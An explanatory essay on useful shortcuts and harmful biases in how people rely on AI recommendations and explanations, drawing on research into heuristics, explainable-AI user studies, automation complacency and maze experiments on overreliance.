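# Useful shortcuts and harmful biases in how people use AI advice and explanations

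## What counts as a bias, and what as a heuristic

People who use AI systems at work seldom examine every output in full. They accept answers that look reasonable, and they often rely on a fluent explanation instead of checking the answer themselves. Researchers usually call such habits cognitive biases, a term that suggests error. Some of these habits lead to serious mistakes, but others save a good deal of time and do little harm.

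For example, an AI system recommends that a bank approve a loan and briefly explains that the applicant has a steady income, little existing debt and no missed payments. The loan officer glances at the reasons, sees nothing odd and approves the loan without opening the bank statements in the file. Whether this was a mistake depends on what the statements would have told her, how often the system errs on files like this one, and what she did with the time she saved. Whether the borrower repays is not enough to settle the question, because both sound and careless decisions can turn out well or badly.

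A heuristic is a simple rule for judging or deciding that uses only part of the available information. For example, an officer deciding on applications might approve whenever the system recommends approval and its reasons look plausible. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgement from a stated norm, whether or not it does harm. An officer who gives irregular income too little weight year after year has a bias, while misreading one figure is just a mistake. An AI explanation is information that accompanies an AI output and shows why the system produced it or how a person can check it.

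Overreliance means accepting wrong AI output, and underreliance means rejecting correct AI output. Researchers also express overreliance as a rate, the share of wrong outputs that people accept. Suppose the officer approves all 200 recommendations she receives in a month, and 8 of them are wrong. Her overreliance rate is 100 per cent, and she has no underreliance. The rate alone is not enough to judge whether she should have worked differently, because finding those 8 errors might have meant reading all 200 files.

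### A bias presupposes a norm

Boonprakong, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *How Do HCI Researchers Study Cognitive Biases?*, define a cognitive bias as a systematic deviation in judgement from the norm of rationality, but this leaves open what that norm is. Waters and Honenberger (2024), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, compare several more exact definitions of bias. Danks and London define it as any deviation from a standard. Waters and Honenberger find this too broad, since every crime deviates from the standard of legal behaviour but hardly anyone would call it a bias. They prefer Kelly's account, on which a bias breaks some symmetry that matters in the context, as a biased coin does. Both accounts require a standard, and a judgement that departs from one standard may come closer to another.

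Anyone who calls the loan officer biased therefore needs to say which norm the officer violated. One possible norm is consistency with logic and probability theory. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment that applies this norm. Participants read short personality sketches of people from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. Half the participants heard that the group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other half heard the reverse. For each sketch, they estimated the probability that the person was an engineer.

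Bayes' rule determines how far the two halves' answers should differ. The odds that a sketch describes an engineer equal the odds in the group, multiplied by a factor for how much better the sketch fits an engineer than a lawyer. Both halves read the same sketch, so this factor cancels when they are compared. The odds should be (0.7/0.3) ÷ (0.3/0.7), or about 5.4 times, as high where engineers are the majority. But both halves gave essentially the same probabilities. They answered 0.5 even for a man whose description contained nothing relevant to either profession, where the right answer was the share of engineers in the group.

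Tversky and Kahneman point out that consistency alone is a weak test of judgment. A gambler who believes that tails becomes likelier with each consecutive head can hold a consistent set of probabilities for the game, but his beliefs still contradict the fact that coin tosses are independent.

Accuracy in the actual environment is a different standard from consistency. It depends on how often the officer decides correctly on the applications she receives, however she reaches her decisions. Baigelenov, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Are Cognitive Biases as Important as they Seem for Data Visualization?*, give a reason to separate the two: a model from logic or statistics may be wrong for the task, in which case deviating from it does not show that the person decided irrationally.

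The remaining norm is accuracy net of time and effort. Suppose the system is wrong on 4 per cent of files, a twenty-minute check would catch half of those errors and never overturn a correct recommendation, and a wrong approval costs the bank $3,000 on average. A check prevents an expected loss of 0.04 × 0.5 × $3,000 = $60 per file. If twenty minutes of the officer's time are worth $20, she should check. On small loans, where an error costs $500, the same check prevents an expected loss of only $10 and still costs $20. A glance is the better policy for those loans, although it makes her decisions slightly less accurate.

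### Two research traditions

Both main traditions in this field go back to Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher. The economic theory of his time assumed that people know the relevant alternatives, have stable preferences and can work out the best option. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon wanted to replace these assumptions with ones that fit the information and computing capacity people actually have. Psychologists and economists call this idea bounded rationality.

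In one of Simon's examples, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it. A rational owner would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but Simon notes that offers may arrive one at a time, and the owner may have to accept or refuse each before the next one comes. He also roughly tested a similar method on two chess positions. Eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, but by searching only for clearly won positions, he cut the lines he had to examine to fewer than 100.

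Tversky and Kahneman studied mental shortcuts, or heuristics, by looking at the errors these shortcuts cause. For example, people judge an object to be nearer when they see it more sharply. This rule has some validity, because the more distant objects in a scene look more blurred, but it makes people overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them in very clear air. These errors are regular enough that researchers can infer the rule from them. Tversky and Kahneman looked for similar patterns in judgements of probability and quantity, and said that the heuristics behind them are usually effective.

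Some of their results are hard to justify by any norm. In one experiment, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65, although the number carried no information about the answer. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect, which counts against the view that they were only saving effort on a question they didn't care about.

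Much of the later work describes shortcuts using dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Boonprakong and colleagues report that psychologists trace biases largely to System 1. Others dispute the division, and a fast judgement can still be correct.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues study where a given shortcut succeeds and where it fails, which they call the study of ecological rationality. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) complain that researchers in the other tradition designed virtually every experiment to show people violating some standard of rationality. One of their examples is a 1973 study in which Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether each of the letters K, L, N, R and V is more frequent in the first or the third position in English words. All five are more frequent in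 the third, but two thirds of participants chose the first position for most of them.

Most consonants, however, are more frequent in the first position. Someone who always answers "first" will be wrong on these five letters but right on most consonants. When Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked about a large sample of letters in 1998, people's estimates roughly followed the true proportions, though they overestimated the low ones and underestimated the high ones. So whether a study finds a serious bias can depend on which cases the researcher tests. The same caution applies to an experiment in which half of the AI's recommendations are wrong, if the real system errs on one in twenty-five.

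The two sides disagree less about the facts than the tone of their dispute suggests. Neither claims that heuristics always work or always fail, and they differ mainly over which norm should come first and which cases make a fair test. The critical view has had more influence on people who design software, at least in data visualisation. Baigelenov and colleagues examined 112 papers on cognitive bias in that field and classed 71 as largely negative about human judgement and none as purely positive. Their count was preliminary and relied on keywords, so the imbalance matters more than the exact figures. Research on AI explanations has at least one exception, a survey by Bertrand and colleagues, who argue that some biases in this setting do no harm.

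### Rational use of a limited mind

Accuracy net of effort is an easy standard to abuse, since almost any lapse saves some effort. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, try to make it strict enough to exclude some lapses. They start from bounded optimality, a concept in AI research. A program is bounded-optimal for a given machine if no other program the machine could run would perform better. Because the comparison covers only programs the machine can run, the standard is attainable by definition, unlike perfect rationality.

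In the human case, the machine is a mind with limited time and computing power, and the programs are ways of thinking. Lieder (2020) therefore defines rationality as reasoning and deciding with strategies that make the best possible use of the mind's limited resources. This approach also gives researchers a reason to look for the causes of a bias before condemning it. Lieder and Griffiths note that a strategy may suit an environment unlike the laboratory task, or that participants may pursue a goal other than the one the experimenter had in mind.

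By this standard, the loan officer's habit of glancing at every statement has to do at least as well as any other routine she could carry out in the same working day. If she could prevent greater losses in the same hours by reading the statements on large loans and skipping those on small ones, her habit falls short. Being busy does not excuse it, because the better routine takes no longer.

Researchers in Gigerenzer's tradition object to this way of thinking. Fu and Sridharan (2026), in *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent*, argue that people have wrongly equated bounded rationality with maximising expected utility. Maximising requires a known set of possible states and outcomes. When no one can list these in advance, they argue, the optimal solution is ill-defined and probability estimates may lose their meaning. This objection has limited force for a bank with twenty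 years of repayment records, but more when the bank has just installed a new AI system and nobody yet knows how it fails.

### Why a biased rule can predict better

The calculation about the twenty-minute check assumes that a person who takes a shortcut gives up some accuracy to save time. But Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that using less information can sometimes make a judgement more accurate, even when getting more would take no time or effort.

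Their main example is take-the-best, a heuristic for judging which of two things ranks higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. A person checks cues one at a time, such as whether each city has a football team in the major league, starting with the most valid cue. A cue's validity is how often it points to the right answer when it points to either one. The person stops at the first cue on which the cities differ and chooses the city it points to. Across 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics, take-the-best used 2.4 cues on average, while multiple regression, the standard statistical method of weighting and adding all the cues, used 7.7. Regression fitted the known data better, but take-the-best was more accurate on new cases. Experienced decision theorists had guessed that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than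 regression.

The explanation lies in a standard result from statistics. When a rule has to be learned from a sample, its expected error on new cases has three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias here is the gap between the truth and the average prediction a rule would give if it were learned afresh from each of many different samples. Variance measures how much those predictions scatter around their average. Noise is the part of the outcome that no rule could predict.

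Suppose a borrower will miss an average of 10 payments in every hundred, and an analyst fits two rules to many samples of past borrowers to estimate that number. The simple rule's estimates average 12, with a variance of 1. The flexible rule's estimates average 10, with a variance of 9. Leaving noise aside, the simple rule has an expected squared error of 2² + 1 = 5, and the flexible rule has 0² + 9 = 9. The simple rule is the better choice even though it is wrong on average, because in practice an analyst has only one sample and cannot average over many.

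Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same effect by fitting curves of increasing complexity to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. More complex curves matched the sample better, but a fairly simple one, a polynomial of degree 4, predicted the other days best. They also ran a test on artificial data generated from a curve they chose, a polynomial of degree 3. A polynomial of degree 2 is biased because it cannot reproduce that curve, but it predicted better than an unbiased polynomial of degree 10, which was flexible enough to fit the noise in each sample.

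The word "bias" has changed its meaning in this argument, which limits what the argument proves. In the equation, bias is a property of average predictions, whereas in Tversky and Kahneman's work it is a departure from a norm of reasoning. In the simulations where Gigerenzer and Brighton separated the components of error, take-the-best had no statistical bias, even though it violates the principle that one should use all the available evidence. Its success or failure came almost entirely from variance. The argument therefore shows that ignoring evidence can improve accuracy, but it doesn't support errors such as letting a wheel of fortune influence an estimate. Waters and Honenberger add that a bias helps only if it has the right direction and size for the situation.

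A loan officer who remembers five of an AI system's mistakes could build an elaborate theory of when to distrust it, but with so few cases the theory would probably reflect coincidences. A cruder rule, such as checking every loan above a certain amount, might serve her better.

### A good rule in the wrong place

A rule's success in one environment does not justify using it in another. Gigerenzer and Brighton accept this, since they hold that no heuristic is good or bad in itself. Simple rules have the greatest advantage when observations are few and noisy, and that advantage can shrink or disappear as data accumulate. In one of their artificial environments, take-the-best did worse than a more laborious version that took account of how the cues depend on one another. They also give the example of a baseball player, who can catch a high ball by running so that the angle of his gaze stays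 constant. The method fails if he applies it when the ball has only just left the bat.

The loan officer can run into the same difficulty without noticing. Suppose she formed her habit on salaried applicants, for whom the system's phrase "steady income" was nearly always accurate. The bank then extends the system to self-employed applicants, whose income the system assesses from a few good months. The explanation on her screen looks the same and she applies the same rule, but she now misses errors that she would have caught by checking the statements.

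Experience may not correct the officer. Tversky and Kahneman observe that people rarely discover their own miscalibration because they do not group their past judgements by how confident they were. Someone would have to collect the judgements he was 90 per cent sure of and count how often he was right. The officer would need a similar tally of the recommendations she accepted after a glance, with separate counts for salaried and self-employed applicants. Even that tally would be incomplete, because applicants the bank turned down never get the chance to show that they would have repaid.

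## A review of 53 biases in the use of AI explanations

The loan officer's habit of glancing at the reasons is one of many that researchers have observed in people who use AI explanations. Bertrand, Belloum and colleagues (2022) reviewed the evidence on these habits in *How Cognitive Biases Affect XAI-assisted Decision-making* and found 53 biases, not all of which they consider harmful. XAI stands for explainable AI, the field that develops methods for producing such explanations.

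### How 285 papers became 53 biases

Bertrand and colleagues began with 285 papers and kept 37 that reveal cognitive biases in the use of XAI systems. They recorded which explanation methods, users and tasks each bias appeared with. According to Brand (2023), who summarised the review under the same title, the reviewers searched several databases by keyword, included only work from 2008 onwards, and followed PRISMA, a standard checklist for reporting how a systematic review selected its studies.

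Some of the 37 papers describe a behaviour without calling it a bias, so the reviewers named it using existing taxonomies, earlier surveys and general knowledge. This let them include relevant findings that a search for the word "bias" would miss, but it made the count depend on their judgement. For example, if a paper reported that doctors accepted a wrong diagnosis after reading a plausible explanation, one reviewer might call this automation bias, the tendency to let an automated recommendation replace one's own search for information. Another might call it confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, if the diagnosis matched the doctors' first guess.

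The figure of 53 is therefore best read as a count of labels, which may include several names for the same tendency. Boonprakong and colleagues note that writers have listed more than 180 cognitive biases, not all of them validated in peer-reviewed studies, and that some recent research reduces most of them to forms of confirmation bias. The figure also does not show how common or harmful any of the 53 is, since a bias found in one small experiment adds as much to the total as one found in ten. Brand adds that the authors do not regard their list as complete.

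### Four relations between biases and explanations

Bertrand and colleagues found that biases influence how developers design explanations and distort how researchers evaluate them. They also found that explanations reduce some biases and make others worse.

Brand's example for design is that people treat explanation as a social process. They expect to interact with whoever is explaining, so they prefer interactive tools. A loan officer might want to ask what the system would have recommended if the applicant had less debt, which she can't do with a fixed list of reasons. The reviewers regard this preference as neither good nor bad, and treat it as a reasonable design constraint. It doesn't seem to be a bias at all, because wanting to ask a follow-up question violates no norm of judgement.

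Biases are a more serious problem in evaluation, because developers often choose an explanation by asking people what they think of it. According to Brand, users' personal preferences, background knowledge and change blindness can all make the results misleading. Change blindness is the failure to notice that something in an image has changed. For example, if participants overlook the difference between two heat maps of an X-ray, they may rate both equally helpful even though only one marks the tumour. The title of *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) gives the same warning about relying on users' own reports.

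Warren and colleagues (2023) showed how far such reports can differ from performance. Participants used a system that predicted whether a driver was over the legal alcohol limit. Some read causal explanations, for example that John was over the limit because he had drunk a lot. Others read counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk less. Participants reported more satisfaction and trust with the counterfactual explanations, but both kinds improved their predictions of the system's decisions equally. A developer who had measured only satisfaction would have concluded that people understood the system better with counterfactuals.

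The main example of a bias that explanations reduce is excessive optimism before using a system. Many people overestimate what an algorithm can do, and Brand reports that explanations temper this by reminding them of its limits. A new loan officer may assume that the system considers everything about an applicant. If the explanation shows that it uses only six figures from the application form, she learns that it cannot take into account a factory closure announced last week. More modest expectations are useful, but she may still miss an error in a particular recommendation.

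Explanations can also make people less critical. Analysing one takes effort, and a user who is short of time may just trust the system. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) cites studies in which providing an explanation increased trust, whatever its quality. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, attributes overtrust partly to a mental shortcut in which people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. Bertrand and colleagues' category also covers people who rely on explanations too little, and people who apply them to questions the explanations cannot answer.

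Training in AI does not remove the problem. The same survey describes a study in which both AI experts and novices put unwarranted faith in numbers. Kaur and colleagues (2020) gave data scientists tools for inspecting a model that predicted people's income from their age, education, marital status and similar data. Such tools are meant to help specialists examine a model critically, but they seemed to encourage the data scientists to decide quickly whether the model was adequate, based on a superficial story about how it worked.

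An explanation can reduce one bias and worsen another. The list of six figures may lower the officer's overall opinion of the system but make her more willing to accept its recommendation on the current file, because six figures look like a thorough assessment. To find out whether the list improves decisions, the bank would have to compare those officers make with and without it.

### Why the reviewers prefer "explanatory heuristics"

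Bertrand and colleagues would in many cases rather call these tendencies explanatory heuristics, because "bias" suggests an error of judgement and many of the tendencies are simply how people explain things. A mechanic who says that a car won't start because the battery is flat leaves out the wiring, the fuel and the starter motor, which also have to work, but the full list wouldn't help her customer. If designers regarded this selectiveness as a bias, they might try to correct it by showing loan officers all forty inputs to a credit model, and the officers would probably stop reading.

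The new term also has a drawback, since "heuristic" can make a harmful tendency sound useful. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) kept the older term and widened its meaning. The review, which covers how people interpret models made of if-then rules, counts some heuristics as cognitive biases because they may lead to biased judgements, even if they are not biases themselves. Both terms group useful tendencies with harmful ones, so a designer still has to tell them apart.

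This is why Bertrand and colleagues ask researchers to establish which biases are negative, positive or neutral. Designers could then protect users from the negative ones and allow for the others. They connect the proposal to Weld and Bansal's (2019) question of whether an explanation system should exploit human limitations or protect people from them. The answer probably differs across the 53 biases, since a designer who wants to correct a user's misplaced faith in numbers may have no reason to discourage the same user from asking questions.

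The reviewers also ask for theoretical work on how to assess decisions people make with XAI, which would help rank the biases by importance. This work would have to come before sorting the biases into positive and negative, because a tendency that makes decisions less accurate may still be positive if it saves enough time.

### Selective, contrastive and simple explanations

The best candidates for the neutral group are three preferences about the form of an explanation. People usually want an explanation to be selective (giving only a few of the causes), contrastive (answering "why this and not that?"), and simple (involving as few separate causes as possible). These preferences are not judgements about the world, so they cannot be right or wrong in the way an estimate can. They affect accuracy only through what the explanation leaves out and what the reader concludes from it.

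To start with selection, suppose a credit model adds up points and recommends approval for any applicant who scores at least 20. For two applicants, Anna and Ben, the officer's screen shows the same three reasons: 30 points for steady income, 20 for low debt and 15 for a clean payment history, or 65 in all. The screen omits the factors that counted against them, which took 5 points off Anna's score and 40 off Ben's, leaving her with 60 and him with 25.

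Suppose that both files overstate the time left on the applicant's employment contract, and that correcting the error would lower each score by 10 points. Anna's score would drop to 50, still high enough for the system to recommend approval, but Ben's would drop to 15 and the system would recommend refusal. The short explanation saves the officer time on Anna's file without harm, but on Ben's it leaves out the factor that matters to the decision. In general, the officer can ignore an omitted factor if no plausible error in it would move the score across the threshold. The bank could keep the three reasons on every screen and add the omitted factors only when the score is close to 20.

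This calculation assumes that the officer only wants to know whether correcting the file would change the recommendation. An auditor who suspects that the model penalises people for their postcode needs to see the postcode's contribution even on Anna's file, where it could not have changed the result.

A contrastive explanation also leaves out some factors, depending on the comparison it makes. An applicant who asks why the bank refused her instead of approving her might learn that the system would have recommended approval if her debt had been $4,000 lower. This is useful if she can pay off $4,000. If she then asks why the bank approved her neighbour, who has the same income and debt, she might learn that the neighbour has had an account for eight years longer. Both answers can be true, but someone who heard only the first could easily take debt for the main reason, when lowering it is just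 the change that would have been enough in her case.

In experiments, the effects of counterfactual explanations also varied by task. These explanations were no better than causal ones at helping people predict the decisions of the system that assessed drivers. But Celar and Byrne (2023) found that they brought people's own decisions about whether to drive closer to the system's recommendations. This helps if the system is usually right about who is over the alcohol limit. If it is often wrong, following it more closely will lead more people to drive drunk or to avoid driving when sober.

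Probability theory gives some support to the preference for simple explanations. Suppose a loan file shows that an applicant's income fell in March and that her rent was late in April. One possible explanation is that she lost her job, which would account for both. Another is that her employer moved its pay date and, separately, her landlord changed banks. Assume that either story would fully account for the record, and that the pay date and the landlord's bank have nothing to do with each other. The single cause is more likely whenever

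P(job loss) > P(new pay date) × P(landlord changes bank)

If 1 per cent of applicants have lost their job, and 5 per cent have been affected by each of the other events, the product on the right is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. Job loss is then four times as likely as the combination. Multiplying two small probabilities gives a much smaller one, so a person who always prefers one cause to two will often be right without calculating anything. But if several large employers have just moved their pay dates and many landlords have changed banks, each event might affect 20 per cent of applicants. The combination would then have a probability of 4 per cent, four times that of job loss. The officer's preference for the simpler story would lead her to refuse people who still have their jobs.

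People can also settle on a simple cause because it is the one they can see. In an experiment by Thorstad and Wolff (2016), participants rode a lift with a man who was secretly working for the researchers. Each time the doors began to close, he moved his hands apart and the doors opened again, because a second assistant, out of sight, was pressing the call button. Most participants' explanations suggested that the man had controlled the doors. When asked how far they had felt this "for a moment", participants gave answers ranging from "somewhat" to "very much so". After reflection, they still tended to believe it, but only "somewhat".

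Outside the laboratory, an event that follows a movement three times in a row is usually connected with it. The researchers had to arrange an unusual coincidence to make this inference fail, but AI systems can produce such coincidences by accident. If self-employed applicants in a bank's records also tend to have short credit histories, an explanation that mentions only self-employment may look convincing even though the model's decisions depend mostly on credit history.

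### The same tendency in different columns

If a preference for few causes helps with one file and does damage with the next, it can't be permanently classed as a negative, positive or neutral bias. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) provides experimental evidence for this. The study examined how well 340 people understood two AI models, one that classified wines by quality and one that classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Participants either predicted the AI's answer or changed one attribute of the wine or mushroom to change that answer.

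Some participants received weights, which show how much each attribute counts towards the prediction. Others received a decision tree, a set of if-then rules that lead step by step to an answer, or a mixture of both. Weights helped most with the wines, where the attributes had a roughly linear relation to the result, and rules helped most with the mushrooms, where the relation was less linear. Rules were also harder to recall than to read, and people working from memory predicted the AI's answers much less accurately. A preference for clear rules would therefore help someone judging mushrooms with the tree on the screen, but could hinder them when judging wines or working from memory.

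The mental strategies that people used with these explanations varied in the same way. The researchers had identified seven strategies by asking 24 students to think aloud. One was to estimate the weighted total, and another was feature attribution, in which a person reasons from the influence of individual attributes. Estimating the total did worse than feature attribution when the values were large. The availability heuristic, which relies on whatever comes to mind most easily, was the least effective strategy for finding a change that would alter the AI's answer.

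Bin Rawshan and colleagues explain such choices with computational rationality, a theory close to Lieder and Griffiths's resource-rational approach. It treats departures from the usual norms as adaptive trade-offs instead of errors. If researchers applied this reading to every case, the negative column would be almost empty. But whether a trade-off is sensible depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In the think-aloud study, the researchers replaced the words "poisonous" and "edible" with "Type 1" and "Type 2", so a wrong answer meant only a wrong label. A quick guess that might be sensible for a student in that study could be terrible for someone deciding what to eat.

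Kliegr and colleagues give a more general reason to distrust a fixed list of biases. They cite research that traces many biases to good heuristics used in the wrong environment. They add that biases are likely to affect how people interpret machine learning output, because this task is unlike the simple, automatic ones to which the human mind is adapted. A tendency that is harmless in conversation may therefore cause trouble when an explanation comes from a credit model, and researchers need to test it there.

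Classifying combinations of a tendency, a task and an environment would make more sense. "Preference for few reasons" is too broad an entry, because the preference could be classed as neutral when staff check applications far above the approval threshold and as negative when they check those near it. The list would be much longer than 53 entries, and nobody could complete it. But a bank would only need the entries for its own tasks, and it could fill in many of them by testing its staff on past files where it knows the right answer.

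A few of the listed tendencies would hardly ever be useful. It is hard to think of a task in which change blindness helps someone evaluate an explanation, although it does no harm when the missed change is unimportant. The same goes for letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate, as Tversky and Kahneman's participants did with the wheel of fortune. A general warning to designers is reasonable for tendencies like these. For most of the others, designers should find out whether the tendency causes errors in their own setting before trying to remove it. Boonprakong and colleagues report that Kliegr and colleagues recommend this order, partly because trying to remove a bias can backfire.

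### Biases that designers can use

Some researchers draw a different distinction, between biases that harm users and biases that designers can use. Boonprakong and colleagues reviewed 127 papers published between January 2010 and May 2024 in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers. They found five kinds of work on cognitive biases: investigating their effects, observing them, measuring them, trying to reduce them, and making use of them. They call cognitive biases a double-edged sword because designers can make use of biases that also distort judgement.

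A bias that is useful to a designer can still harm the user. Suppose loan officers tend to keep whatever option the screen has already selected. Preselecting "open the statements" for large loans would lead more officers to check them, while preselecting "approve" would lead more to skip the check. Whether the officers' tendency helps or harms depends on which default the bank chooses. Boonprakong and colleagues cite both helpful and harmful uses of bias. Dark patterns are interface designs that exploit biases to manipulate people. Nudges are small interface changes that steer people's choices, and an earlier survey by Caraban and colleagues found that most of the nudges it covered encouraged reflection fairly openly rather than manipulating users covertly.

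Pareek, Boonprakong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding, Mitigating, and Leveraging Cognitive Biases to Calibrate Trust* that designers should treat biases as features of human thinking that a system has to take into account. The paper is a proposal for a workshop at CHI 2026, a large conference on human-computer interaction, and reports no new experiments. It cites two attempts to use biases for the user's benefit. Danry and colleagues used the framing effect, in which people respond differently to information depending on how it is presented, to help people recognise logically flawed statements. Ma and colleagues used anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first information received, to increase people's trust in an AI.

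The study by Danry and colleagues has the more convincing aim, because people who become better at recognising flawed statements have improved their judgement. More trust is an improvement only where people had trusted the system too little, and Pareek and colleagues themselves warn that first impressions of an AI can shape later judgements regardless of its accuracy.

Pareek and colleagues add that both reducing and exploiting biases may take some control away from users, because biases usually operate automatically and without awareness. A loan officer can question a written instruction to open the statements, but she may never notice that a preselected option has determined her decision. Pareek and colleagues leave open whether designers should use biases in this way at all.

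## Accepting a machine's output without checking it

A loan officer who approves files after a glance is in a similar position to a pilot flying on autopilot. Both supervise an automated system that is usually right, and both have other work to do. Psychologists studied this situation in aviation long before banks used AI. They often blamed missed errors on complacency, which means monitoring a system less than is optimal. More recent research on AI advice treats skipping a check as a choice people make by weighing the effort of checking against its benefit.

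### Missed failures in a flight simulator

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reports that investigations of several major aviation incidents cited pilot complacency as a contributing factor. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested for complacency in the laboratory. Forty participants flew a simulated plane on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the plane's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves. Its detection rate stayed constant, either low or high, for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

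After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than participants with the changing one. Merritt and colleagues add that the effect was greatest when reliability was both constant and high. But when participants only had to watch the systems, without also steering a plane, they noticed failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

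Later experiments support the view that people move their attention to the tasks they have to do by hand. Metzger and Parasuraman tracked operators' eyes in 2005 and found that those who missed the automation's errors had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. Two other groups moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, where participants could hardly avoid seeing it, but this did not solve the problem, which suggests that people can look at a display without attending to it.

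People can also look at the relevant information and misunderstand it. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* describes an experiment in which participants guided a convoy of three vehicles while a software agent suggested routes. The researchers used eye movements to try to distinguish participants who accepted a bad route out of complacency from those who had misunderstood the information. A bank could make a similar distinction by recording whether an officer who approved a bad loan had opened the statements.

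*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of this research, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it. According to Merritt and colleagues, the review also points out that giving priority to the manual tasks may be rational, particularly when the automation is very reliable. If so, some operators whom researchers called complacent were dividing their attention sensibly.

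### What an optimal monitor would miss

Moray and Inagaki made this objection in 2000, and Moray repeated it in 2003. They wrote that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations). A missed failure proves complacency only if the operator looked less often than an optimal monitor would have, because even an optimal monitor misses some failures.

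Suppose a warning light stays on for 10 seconds, and steering leaves the operator time for only one quick look every 20 seconds. If she looks every 20 seconds, she will miss half of the warnings. An operator who looks only every 40 seconds will miss three quarters of them. Only the second operator is complacent, because she had time to look more often. An investigator who knew only about a single missed warning could not tell which operator had been on duty.

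To apply this standard, researchers need to know how often an optimal monitor would look. This is an example of a rational benchmark, the best expected result someone could achieve by making full use of the available information. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, calculated such a benchmark for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. Their model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks, and the optimal strategy has the lowest penalty. They could then calculate how far participants fell short of the benchmark.

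Bagheri and Jamieson applied the model to data from earlier experiments and found that participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently. They concluded that complacency did not explain the poor overall performance, because these participants' monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas people who are growing complacent should get worse as the machine keeps succeeding. The participants may still have been learning how to divide their attention among the tasks.

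The re-analysis does not show that these participants monitored well, since their strategy was still not optimal. The re-analysis also depends on the costs assumed in the model, where the optimal strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. That would make sense for an operator who must catch every failure. If a failure is visible for 10 seconds, she has to look every 10 seconds, whether failures come once an hour or once a month. But an operator who is free to weigh the effort of looking against the loss from a missed failure should look less often at a system that rarely fails.

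Merritt and colleagues asked 475 online respondents about their attitudes to using automation to relieve a heavy workload and, separately, to monitoring it. Only their attitudes to monitoring were related to how often they said they would check an automated system in a series of imagined situations. A person who is glad to hand work to a machine may therefore still intend to check it, although the study did not measure actual behaviour.

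### Five experiments with mazes

Unlike the routine in the flight simulator, AI advice often comes with an explanation. In most earlier experiments, explanations either left overreliance unchanged or made it worse, even though a wrong explanation should help readers spot a wrong answer. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that the explanations in those experiments took too much work to check. In one experiment, an AI estimated the calories in a photographed meal and explained its answer by listing the calories in each ingredient. Judging those figures and adding them up takes about as much effort as estimating the total without the AI.

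Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of engaging with a task, by solving it alone or verifying the AI's answer, against those of simply accepting the answer. On this view, an explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes verification much easier. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people achieved on their own in pilot studies.

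The mazes were 10×10, 25×25 or 50×50 squares. Some participants saw only the AI's suggested exit, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so a participant could find the mistake by following the line. Participants got feedback on their answers during practice but not in the main part of the study, and nobody told them how accurate the AI was.

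The first study compared mazes of different sizes, with and without highlighted paths. The second added written directions such as "left, up, right", which participants had to trace through the maze themselves. The fourth study used only the largest mazes and paid participants either $0.01 or $0.50 for each correct answer. The table shows the main differences in overreliance, each with a range that has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true difference, according to the statistical model. A positive number means overreliance was higher in the condition named first.

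| Study | Conditions compared | Mazes | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25×25 against 10×10, no explanation | Both sizes | 3.97 | 2.53 to 5.48 |
| 1 | No explanation against highlighted path | 10×10 | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| 1 | No explanation against highlighted path | 25×25 | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| 1 | No explanation against highlighted path | 50×50 | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
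| 2 | Written directions against highlighted path | 25×25 | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| 2 | Written directions against highlighted path | 50×50 | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| 4 | $0.01 against $0.50 per correct answer | 50×50 | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |
| 4 | No explanation against highlighted path | 50×50 | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |

These numbers are coefficients from a statistical model. They cannot be percentage points, because one interval in the third study extends to 154. Readers can therefore learn the direction and certainty of each effect from them, but little about its practical size.

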